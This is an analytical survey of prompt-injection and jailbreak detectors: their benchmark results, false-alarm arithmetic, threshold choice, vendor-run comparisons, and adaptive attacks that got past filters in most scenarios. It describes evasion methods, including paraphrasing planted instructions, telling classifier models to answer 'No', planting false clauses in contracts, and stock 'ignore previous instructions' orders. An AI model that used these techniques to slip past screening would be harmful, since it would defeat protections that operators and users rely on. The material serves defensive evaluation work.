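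Biswas concludes that the detectors respond more to harmful content than to the presence of an injected instruction. This describes the larger Prompt Guard well, as it scored harmful wording much higher in both settings. It describes Protect AI v2 less well, because that detector scored harmless-sounding instructions higher than harmful ones when the instructions stood alone.

Protect AI v2's scores depended on the surrounding text. A harmless-sounding instruction scored 0.007 with 600 characters of ordinary prose around it and 0.600 with the same amount of neutral padding. A Protect AI detector was also weak against fluent padding in the Prompt Overflow tests.

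Biswas added a sentence to each attack telling the classifier that the content was safe and that it should answer "No". The larger Prompt Guard's miss rate fell from 56% to 4% because the added command resembled an attack. A general-purpose Qwen model used as a detector partly followed the instruction, missing 31 attacks it had previously caught and catching 10 it had previously missed.

These results come from a fairly narrow sample. The 210 planted attacks all came from one benchmark, BIPIA. The inputs were also short, with a median of 19 tokens in Biswas's length check, so the results provide little evidence about long documents.

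### The cost of rewriting an attack

If detectors respond to wording, an attacker can try to evade them by rephrasing the injected instruction. Biswas had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 91 planted instructions, keeping the instruction but making it sound like ordinary document text. Biswas's program then chose the paraphrase of each instruction that the detector rated least suspicious.

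| | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Protect AI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before rewriting | 59% | 65% |
| Missed after rewriting | 99% | 87% |
| Worked on the guarded model before rewriting | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Worked on the guarded model after rewriting | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Both missed and worked after rewriting | 15.4% | 16.5% |

The rewritten attacks evaded the classifiers much more often, but their gentler wording also made the guarded model less likely to obey. An attacker who rewrote every attack might even have succeeded less often overall. If the original attacks that each classifier missed worked as often as the rest, about 23% of the originals would have both passed Prompt Guard and worked, and about 25% would have done so with Protect AI. Both figures are higher than those after rewriting.

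A more sensible attacker would rewrite only the attacks that the detector caught. The program also chose paraphrases only by the detector's score, without checking whether they still worked as attacks. Biswas regards the results as a lower bound because the test used one rewriting model, a fixed prompt and only four paraphrases per attack. Attackers who optimise against the detector are likely to find better compromises between evading it and keeping the attack effective.

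### Why the training examples matter

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) compared fifteen detectors on the text that software tools return to AI agents. The text came from AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant with access to things like e-mail, travel bookings and a bank account, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct sequence of tool calls for each task to get outputs known to be harmless, then planted attacks in them. The table gives the share of attacks that five of the detectors caught, with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless inputs.

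| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Wolf Defender | 74% | 91% | 4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo. Its published training data explains much of the difference, because it includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, such as e-mails and tables with and without planted attacks. Liu tested it on BIPIA attacks that were not in that data, but they appeared in the same kinds of e-mail and table.

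Training on an attack's text did not help PIGuard catch that attack in a new setting. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as part of a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52% of the tool outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 56% of those containing one of the other nine. Shire and Kim found a comparable gap in one of their own detectors, which caught at least 99% of attacks phrased in medical, legal or financial terms but only 44% of those phrased in programming terms.

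Better training data can help, as the Horizon-Labs classifier shows. Its developer trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. It scored highest on both agent benchmarks while flagging almost no harmless outputs. Liu searched five of its training sources and found none of the test attacks in them.

Even so, most detectors had trouble detecting planted instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these in BIPIA, the test that resembles its training data. The next best detector caught 39%, and the others for which Liu reported results by attack type caught at most 20%. Researchers disagree about whether these misses count as failures. Biswas left out instructions such as those to recommend a book, because a detector may be right to classify them as harmless. Whether such an instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user asked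 for, and most of these detectors receive neither piece of information.

### Planted clauses in legal contracts

Contracts are hard to screen because they are full of legitimate commands. The other party usually writes part of the text and may want an AI reviewer to overlook something. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven openly available detectors on contracts. All three work at Ivo AI, which has its own contract-review system.

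They first ran the detectors on unaltered contracts, 683 private commercial ones and 510 public ones. They then planted nine instructions in 60 contracts from each collection. Four used language typical of prompt injection, such as a fake system message. The other five looked like contract clauses or drafting notes and told an automated reviewer, for instance, to record a false answer or to leave a topic out of its summary.

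For comparison, they wrote a keyword rule before scoring any contracts. Its five patterns cover phrases such as an order to ignore or disregard earlier instructions. The table compares the rule with six of the detectors. It shows clean contracts flagged at each detector's default threshold, and detection rates at a threshold that allows 1% false positives.

| Detector | Clean contracts flagged, private | Clean contracts flagged, public | Attacks caught, private | Attacks caught, public |
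|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule (no threshold) | 0.3% | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| Horizon-Labs | 15% | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| PIGuard | 9% | 12% | 5% | 31% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 1% | 0.2% | 21% | 24% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Protect AI v2 | 61% | 43% | 0% | 2% |
| DistilBERT | 92% | 100% | 0% | 3% |

None of the eleven detectors was better than the keyword rule on both false positives and false negatives. The highest false-positive rates are partly due to the contracts' length. A typical contract fills 13 windows of 512 tokens, and the whole document is flagged if any one window is.

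The rule's 22% represents only two of the nine planted instructions, the two that contain a textbook order to ignore earlier instructions. The rule would have scored higher on a test with more attacks of that kind, and zero on a test without them. Shire and Kim's own list of patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their ordinary test set. The comparison is more useful as evidence about the classifiers, which have millions of parameters but did little better than five patterns.

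Heimann and colleagues then examined what the classifiers were responding to. They built 504 sentences by varying what an instruction asked for, whom it addressed and how it was phrased. The harmless versions asked an AI reviewer, for example, to include the contract's effective date. The harmful ones told it to hide or falsify a finding.

Adding a stock order to ignore previous instructions raised the larger Prompt Guard 2 model's average score from 0.04 to 0.94. The model flagged harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate, and Horizon-Labs flagged harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. Wolf Defender was the best of the eleven detectors at separating the two, flagging harmful requests 28 percentage points more often. More than half of the detectors gave a sentence a lower score when it explicitly addressed an AI system, even though an ordinary contract clause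 would rarely address one.

Surrounding text made attacks harder to detect. Protect AI v1 flagged three of the four prompt-like attacks when it scored them alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. The five attacks written as clauses were hard to detect even alone. No detector that passed most clean contracts flagged more than two of them.

Large general-purpose models did much better. Heimann and colleagues asked two Claude models whether each passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged none of the clean contracts, while the cheaper Haiku 4.5 flagged 2% of the private ones and 5% of the public ones. When Haiku screened every private contract and Opus checked only Haiku's alerts, the pair caught 90% of the attacks with no false positives, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone.

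Model size probably matters. In Liu's tests, two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on agents, fewer than the best small classifiers caught. Attackers can also aim instructions at a language model that acts as a detector, as Biswas's test with Qwen showed. Heimann and colleagues did not measure how long their method takes. A delay could matter more in a live chat than in a contract review.

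They also planted three statements that gave no instruction. One claimed that lawyers for both sides had already confirmed that the contract contained no service-level commitments. The eleven classifiers did about as well on these as guessing. The Claude models caught some, and Haiku caught more than Opus. Such statements are worded like ordinary contract language, so the only sure way to expose a false one is to check it against the other clauses.

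## False alarms and the choice of threshold

Biswas and Liu both set their detectors to flag 1% of harmless inputs. Because attacks are rare on most services, even this low rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a service screens a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. Each day it flags 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

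Precision is the share of alerts that are real:

precision = rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

Here q is the base rate (the share of requests that are attacks), r is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate.

Making the detector more sensitive barely raises the share of alerts that are real. Catching all 100 attacks would add only ten true alerts to set against the 9,999 false ones, and lowering the threshold to catch them would also flag more harmless requests. If the lower threshold caught 99 attacks but flagged 5% of harmless requests, each extra attack caught would add about 4,400 false alarms. For half the alerts to be real with 90 attacks caught, the detector could raise only 90 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

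*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

The sums look much better when attacks are common. The table uses the same detector throughout.

| Attacks per million requests | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
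|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90.9% |

Operators rarely know their own base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of rates.

Blocking can be worthwhile even when precision is low. In the first row, the service refuses about 111 honest requests for each attack it stops, which is worthwhile if an attack does more than 111 times as much harm as a refusal. That could be true for a service that handles bank transfers but is unlikely for a recipe chatbot.

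False alarms are more disruptive for agents, because one task can involve many tool outputs and a single alert may stop it. If a task has 20 outputs, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless tasks will fail. In Liu's replay of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the tool outputs at its default threshold, enough to stop 60% of the tasks. One of the flagged outputs only confirmed that a password had changed. Protect AI v2 would have stopped 69% of the tasks, although it flagged only about 1% of ordinary e-mails and web pages. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model would have stopped 2%, and the smaller one none.

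### Trigger words

A programmer who asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning is making a harmless request, but the word "ignore" is common in prompt injections. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test called NotInject to measure how often such words cause false alarms. They looked for words more typical of attacks than of ordinary prompts, then narrowed the list with help from a language model and three people with security expertise. A model wrote 339 harmless prompts containing one, two or three of the words, and the researchers checked them by hand.

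| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99% | 97% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43% | 49% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, asked to act as a detector | 13% | 79% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 77% |

The attacks came from other collections. Lakera Guard, the only commercial screening product in the comparison, raised few false alarms but missed nearly half the attacks.

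The 99% figure for Prompt Guard may overstate the problem. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) report in *PromptShield* that this version labels even the message "hello!" as an "injection". After contacting Prompt Guard's developers, they concluded that its "jailbreak" label was closer to their definition of prompt injection. If Li and Liu counted either label as an alert, that would explain much of the 99% figure.

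InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own detector. After a first round of training, they tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They then had a model write 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject prompts it flagged fell from 36% to 13%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

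This training did not solve the problem of false alarms in agents. InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores on every input in Liu's tests, so the detector that would have stopped 60% of harmless tasks had already received the training. A password confirmation contains no order to ignore anything, but Liu's experiments suggest that the format of tool outputs contributed to the false alarms. Removing the field names from another set of outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20% to 6.7%, with almost no change in the share of attacks it caught.

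Newer models do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged at most 2.7% of the prompts, however many trigger words they contained, while IBM's Granite model flagged 1.8% of those with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. But these are general safety models, and Llama Guard 3's results show that such a model can avoid false alarms while missing most injections.

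### PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim published PIDS-Bench in September 2026 to measure missed attacks and false alarms together. They argue that researchers rely too heavily on F1, a score that combines precision with recall, the share of attacks caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that catches 70 of 100 attacks and raises 10 false alarms has a precision of 0.875, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.78.

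They tested seven detectors. Three were their own, trained on 27,093 prompts: a DeBERTa model, a smaller DistilBERT model and a simple model that gives weights to words and word pairs. Protect AI v2 and DeBERTa-PI are ready-made injection detectors, and Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 served as examples of broader safety models. A list of text patterns provided a reference point. Besides an ordinary test of 3,918 prompts, there were five stress sets:

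- 1,472 harmless prompts about security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models, 872 of them from public collections and 600 written for the test
- 405 attacks with disguised spelling, of kinds included in the in-house models' training data
- 2,297 prompts with the different types of attack in more equal numbers
- 2,000 prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming, half of them attacks
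- 1,998 reformatted prompts, half of them attacks, wrapped in JSON, padded with other text or given a prefix that resembles a developer's instructions

The table shows results at a threshold of 0.5 for the three in-house detectors and at the default settings for the others.

| Detector | F1, ordinary test | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless security prompts flagged, public | Harmless security prompts flagged, written for the test | Reformatted harmless prompts flagged |
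|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, in-house | 0.988 | 99% | 31% | 48% | 81% |
| DistilBERT, in-house | 0.983 | 99% | 46% | 48% | 78% |
| Word weights, in-house | 0.966 | 97% | 46% | 33% | 79% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.904 | 91% | 8% | 41% | 45% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 97% | 83% | 77% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 32% | 10% | 22% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 48% | 24% | 10% | 22% |

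The in-house DeBERTa model flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts on the ordinary test, but it blocked almost a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. DeBERTa-PI caught 97% of disguised attacks, which is less impressive given its false alarms, since a detector that flags nearly everything will catch most disguised attacks.

The pattern list caught almost none of the ordinary attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts. Security vocabulary alone can evidently cause false alarms, even without a trained model. In the word-weight model, "tool", "internal" and "disregard" were among the strongest signs of an attack. It gave 0.72 to a question about why an order to disregard the system prompt is risky.

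Shire and Kim then looked for a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public security prompts. They trained each in-house detector five times and tried thresholds from 0 to 1, but no threshold met both targets. With F1 held at 0.95 or above, the lowest average false-positive rates were 23% for DeBERTa, 28% for DistilBERT and 24% for the word-weight model. They did not run this search on the other four detectors.

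The scores explain why changing the threshold helped so little. In one DeBERTa run, 63% of the harmless security prompts scored 0.1 or less and 32% scored 0.9 or more, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would remove very few false alarms. Most of these false alarms were confident errors, like the misses that Biswas measured. An operator who gives up the F1 target can get fewer false alarms, but the filter will catch fewer attacks. A DistilBERT threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless security prompts caught only 79% of the ordinary attacks, even though Shire and Kim used the correct answers to choose it.

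Shire and Kim also added 419 harmless security-related examples to the training data. On the prompts written for the test, DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% and DistilBERT's from 48% to 1.2%. On the public prompts, DeBERTa's rate stayed at 31%, while DistilBERT's fell from 46% to 39%, a change that was not statistically significant across the five training runs. Results with 100, 200 or 300 added examples were similar, so more examples of the same kind probably wouldn't help. Examples resembling the public prompts might, but Shire and Kim did not test this. A vendor could accurately report almost no false alarms on harmless prompts that its staff wrote, while its customers still get many.

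Shire and Kim chose the prompts for their subject matter, so these rates do not predict how often a detector would block people in live use. If 2% of an application's harmless requests resembled the public security prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test, the DeBERTa model would flag about 1.8% of all harmless requests. On a help desk for security staff, the rate could be closer to 31%.

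The benchmark covers only single messages in English, and its attackers do not adapt to the detector. It also does not test whether an attack that gets past the detector would work on the guarded model.

Another weakness of F1 is that it depends on how common attacks are. Attacks make up 53% of the ordinary test. Shire and Kim calculate that the DeBERTa model's precision would fall to 43% if one request in 100 were an attack, and to 7% if one in 1,000 were. At the lower rate, its F1 would be about 0.13 instead of 0.988.

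### Detection at very low false-positive rates

Jacob and colleagues argue that researchers should first decide what rate of false alarms is tolerable, then measure how many attacks a detector catches at that rate. They doubt that any model provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. In their test, the first Prompt Guard flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs and caught 22.8% of attacks at its default threshold of 0.5. Lowering the false-positive rate to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, at which it caught only 12.8% of attacks.

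Their own detector, PromptShield, comes in several sizes. The table shows the share of attacks that two versions of PromptShield and three older detectors caught at four false-positive rates. A dash means no usable threshold achieved that rate.

| Detector | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | – |
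| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| Protect AI v2 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | – |

On the service with a million requests and 100 attacks, the large PromptShield model would catch about 95 attacks at the 1% setting, with 9,999 false alarms. At 0.05% it would catch about 48, with 500 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alerts would be real.

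AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so it hides these differences. The two PromptShield models' scores of 0.998 and 0.976 look similar, but at a 1% false-positive rate the larger model catches more than twice as many attacks.

To set a threshold this way, an operator scores a large sample of harmless requests and finds the score that only the target share of them exceed. With 100,000 requests and a target of 0.1%, 100 should score above the threshold. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the same data they used to measure detection, and acknowledge that they should have used separate data. Very low rates are also hard to measure. Their test had about 24,000 inputs in total, so a false alarm rate of 0.05% would mean at most about 12 false alarms.

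A threshold chosen on one kind of traffic may not suit another. Jacob and colleagues trained one version of PromptShield without chatbot messages and set its threshold to flag 0.05% of harmless inputs from applications that combine a developer's instructions with other text. It flagged 0.32% of ordinary chatbot messages, about six times the target. Including chatbot messages in the training data reduced that rate to 0.06%.

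Detection rates may also be lower for unfamiliar attacks. Most of the test attacks added an instruction to a harmless document in one of a few standard ways, and the training data included the same methods with different wording. Jacob and colleagues left out attacks optimised by computer.

### Which attacks a looser threshold loses

Loosening a threshold means raising the score at which the service flags an input. Suppose five attacks score 0.99, 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.02. At a threshold of 0.5 the service catches the first four, at 0.7 it catches three and at 0.9 only two. As the threshold rises, the service stops catching the subtlest attacks first, because their scores are closest to those of harmless requests. The attack at 0.02 gets through at all three thresholds, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably flag a great many harmless requests.

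Reducing false alarms can sharply reduce the share of attacks a detector catches. On a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the attacks at a threshold that flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. When Liu moved the threshold to flag only 1% of the harmless outputs, PIGuard caught 2% of the attacks.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors at their default settings, which produced few false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. The table compares three kinds of jailbreak. AIM uses a fixed role-play template. PAIR has a language model rewrite a request repeatedly until the guarded model complies, so its wording varies much more. The PAIR ranges cover attacks on three guarded models.

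| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | AIM caught | Base64 caught | PAIR caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.6% | 100% | 0% | 33–34% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 2.2% | 55% | 0% | 40–54% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% | 49% | 100% | 49–67% |

Prompt Guard fits the expected pattern, catching every template attack but only a third of the reworded ones. Llama Guard 4 breaks the pattern, missing half the template attacks but catching every Base64 request, all of which Prompt Guard missed. Which attacks are easier to catch therefore depends on the detector. Chang and colleagues did not vary the thresholds, so we can't tell from their results which of the missed attacks a different threshold would catch.

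### What the operator can do with an alert

An operator can log flagged inputs instead of blocking them. This avoids blocking honest users, but it lets attacks through, and somebody has to read the log. The detector in the opening example raises 10,089 alerts a day. At one minute each, checking them would take 168 hours, which is a day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts.

A slower, more accurate detector could do some of that checking. Chang and colleagues' system calls a language model several times per request. In one test, its input check caught 93% of jailbreaks, but it took 6.8 seconds and cost about $0.006 per request. Checking a million requests a day would cost about $6,000, while checking only the 10,089 alerts would cost about $61. Checking only the alerts cannot recover attacks that the first detector passed, so the first detector's threshold has to be fairly sensitive.

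Asking the user for confirmation is less disruptive than refusing, but it only works if the user reads the question. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But if 99% of a detector's alerts were false, users would learn to click "approve" without paying close attention.

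The operator can also set different thresholds for different actions. Cloudflare's customers, for example, can write separate rules for its 1-to-99 injection score. An application might answer a question despite a moderately suspicious score but refuse to send money or email a file. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* points out that checking only high-value decisions can raise the base rate among the cases checked, and therefore the precision.

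Suppose 10,000 of the million requests lead to a payment or an outgoing e-mail, and 50 of the 100 attacks are among them. Applied only to those requests, the same detector would raise 45 true alerts and about 100 false ones, few enough for a person to review. Nearly a third of the alerts would be real. The other 50 attacks, such as those that only plant false information in an answer, would be missed unless a detector with a looser threshold caught them.

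## How the products are tested, and how they fare against adaptive attackers

A buyer needs to know how a detector's detection rate was measured, as well as its false-positive rate. The detection rate applies to one detector, at one threshold, on one collection of attacks, and it can change greatly with the choice of attacks. For example, a detector might catch 99% of jailbreaks copied from public collections but only 35% of instructions planted in documents. It would score 93% on a test with 90% copied jailbreaks and 10% planted instructions, but 41% if those proportions were reversed.

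Bad results are more informative than good ones. A detector that misses half of a set of crude, well-known attacks will probably miss them in use too, while one that catches them all may still fail against a new attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust, so a good result means more the harder the testers tried to break the product.

Small tests add statistical uncertainty. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, ran each detector 60 times per agent on harmless pages and recorded no false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags harmless pages 5% of the time would still raise no alarms in 60 independent runs about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The study's runs were also not independent, because they covered only ten websites, with three runs per page.

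### Tests that resemble the training data

The easiest way to get a high detection rate is to train on attacks like those in the test. The web-agent study did this deliberately, further training a detector called WARD-2B on the study's attack pages and retesting it with two agents. To measure false alarms, the study replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices.

| | WARD-2B | After retraining |
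|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, computer-use agent | 91.5% | 0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, browser-use agent | 87.0% | 0% |
| False alarms, computer-use agent | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms, browser-use agent | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The problem is not solved, although the first two rows alone make it look solved. The retrained detector also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, where the original had flagged none. It may have learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks.

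Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate reveals this kind of improvement. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal states, using false-positive limits of 5% and 1%, and treats 1% as closer to what a working service needs. It also checks whether a threshold set on curated harmless prompts still holds on traffic that resembles real use. Its attackers only submit published jailbreaks, without trying to evade the detector, so any weakness it finds exists before an attacker adapts.

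Overlap between training and test data is often harder to spot than in the WARD experiment. PIGuard appeared to do very well on BIPIA until Liu found that the test overlapped with its training data. Shire and Kim found a similar problem with false alarms. Retraining removed the false alarms on prompts they had written, but mostly not on prompts from elsewhere. Testing on many unrelated datasets makes it harder for a detector to benefit from having trained on similar data. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tested three openly available guardrails on 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and harmless text. Averaged over the datasets, the guardrails missed between 46% and 59% of what they should have flagged, with false-positive rates of 6% to 10%. The researchers, who all work at Microsoft, warn that benchmark results may be a poor guide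 to performance in production.

### Who runs the test, and who may

Many comparisons of screening products come from companies that sell one. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compared products from Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Guardrails AI with the guardrails sold by Enkrypt AI, which employed all five authors. The paper's general conclusion, that stronger security tends to make a system less usable, fits the evidence on thresholds and does little to promote guardrails. A ranking of the five products deserves more caution, because Enkrypt sells one of them.

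A vendor can bias such a ranking without being dishonest. Its staff know the best settings for their own product and may leave the other products at their default settings. They may also draw the test attacks from the same sources as their product's training data. A rival could run the same comparison with its own attacks and rank first.

Sellers of security tests have the opposite incentive. Mindgard, one such seller, employs most of the people who wrote the Hackett study of disguised prompts. Outsiders would have trouble testing Mindgard's own software in the same way, because its *End User License Agreement* forbids customers to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking" of the company's materials or to probe the software for vulnerabilities.

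Similar terms are common among AI model providers. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that six of nine restrict benchmarking. Some forbid it outright, while others forbid customers to use the service to develop a competing product, a clause the provider could try to invoke against a rival's test. Cohere scored highest of the nine on published transparency documents, yet its terms ban benchmarking. The sample did not include screening services, so a buyer has to read the contract for the particular filter.

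*IBIB* (2026) shows how a company can handle both problems openly. It ranks eleven enterprise AI systems. Everyone who wrote it works for Iterate.ai, which competes with the sellers of several of those systems. The team disclosed this, reviewed the providers' public terms before publication and released a dated record of what it found. Keeping test data private stops vendors from training on it, but, as the team acknowledged, readers cannot check results based on it.

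Restrictive terms may be one reason researchers so often test detectors that anyone can download, though convenience is probably a bigger one. Public evidence is scarcest for the services that companies pay for.

### When the test measures something else

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails, including commercial services, on more than 100,000 examples, with each product at its default settings. The table shows the share of unsafe examples that four of the guardrails caught in four of the subject areas.

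| Guardrail | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI moderation (OmniMod) | 14.7% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 27.9% | 53.0% | 33.1% | 79.7% |
| IBM Granite Guardian, 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 90.0% |

This result doesn't prove that Microsoft's AI firewall misses every attack on a bank, because most of the examples are not attempts to trick a model. Kang and colleagues collected over 150 policy documents from regulators, bar associations, employers and social media platforms, and extracted more than 1,000 rules from them. They then had language models write text that broke each rule, along with a harmless version that differed as little as possible. The finance examples cover subjects such as market manipulation, discriminatory lending and hiding who owns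 a company.

A moderation service set up to catch hate speech or violence is not designed to flag a polite question about hiding a company's owner. The results are good evidence that a bank should not expect default moderation to enforce financial rules. Kang and colleagues do not report testing Prompt Shields, Microsoft's screen for attacks, so the results do not show how well it works.

A separate test used adversarial inputs, made by adding text to unsafe examples to mislead the guardrail. It covered only five guardrails and used only examples that all five had previously caught. The added text got 20% of the examples past WildGuard, the most resistant of the five, and 93% past the 5B version of Granite Guardian, the least resistant. The test did not include the Microsoft, Amazon or OpenAI moderation services, so the paper's abstract overstates the result in describing all the models as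 vulnerable to optimised attacks.

### Attackers who can try again

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters against adaptive attackers in October 2025. Three were open detectors from Protect AI, Meta (Prompt Guard) and the PIGuard project, and the fourth was Google's commercial Model Armor. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, so they had no obvious commercial reason to make Model Armor look bad.

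The test used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, each combining a user's task with a planted instruction to do something else. An automated search wrote the planted text and revised it after each attempt based on what happened, including the filter's verdict and confidence score. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and succeeded if any version got the agent to carry out the attacker's task.

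The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
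| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard would have earned a perfect score on a static test, but the adaptive search beat it in 71% of scenarios. It still did better than the other filters, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without a filter. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their limited resistance if tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. PIGuard's poor detection rate at 1% false positives in Liu's AgentDojo tests supports that doubt.

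The success rates count scenarios, not attempts, which makes them look very different from a detector's miss rate. If each attempt has an independent probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a filter and model together stop 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99.9% chance in 800. Real attempts aren't independent, and the search used its failed attempts to guide later ones, so its chances should have improved over time.

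The filters slowed the search, raising its median number of queries from 13 to between 21 and 46, although these medians exclude the scenarios in which it never succeeded. Adaptive attacks on query-history detectors for images also succeeded but needed more requests.

This test gave the attacker an important advantage, because someone who plants text in a web page normally receives no confidence score and may never find out what the agent did. But an attacker can download the three open detectors and use them to score drafts privately, and could try to practise on Model Armor as a paying customer.

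People also succeeded without the scores. More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Nobody told them that a filter might be present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They produced hundreds of successful attacks across the filters, including 123 under the strictest setting.

The share of contest entries that succeeded is a poor measure of a filter. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the guarded model, 9.3% of entries succeeded without a filter and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers that much. The two challenges may have attracted people of different skill, or some entrants may have reused attacks that had worked before.

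The results also depend on which model the filter protects. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so a vendor that tested its filter in front of that model could have reported that no attacks succeeded. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time both without a filter and with Prompt Guard. Model Armor reduced its success rate to 56% and PIGuard to 49%, so both helped more than they did with Gemini.

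Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Those may be most of the attacks many companies face. The researchers found no sign that adding more filters solves the underlying problem. Many successful attacks read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop real ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

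The best evidence that screening can withstand determined people comes from Anthropic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

1. While the model reads the prompt and writes its answer, a probe takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way. This costs almost nothing because the model has already computed them.
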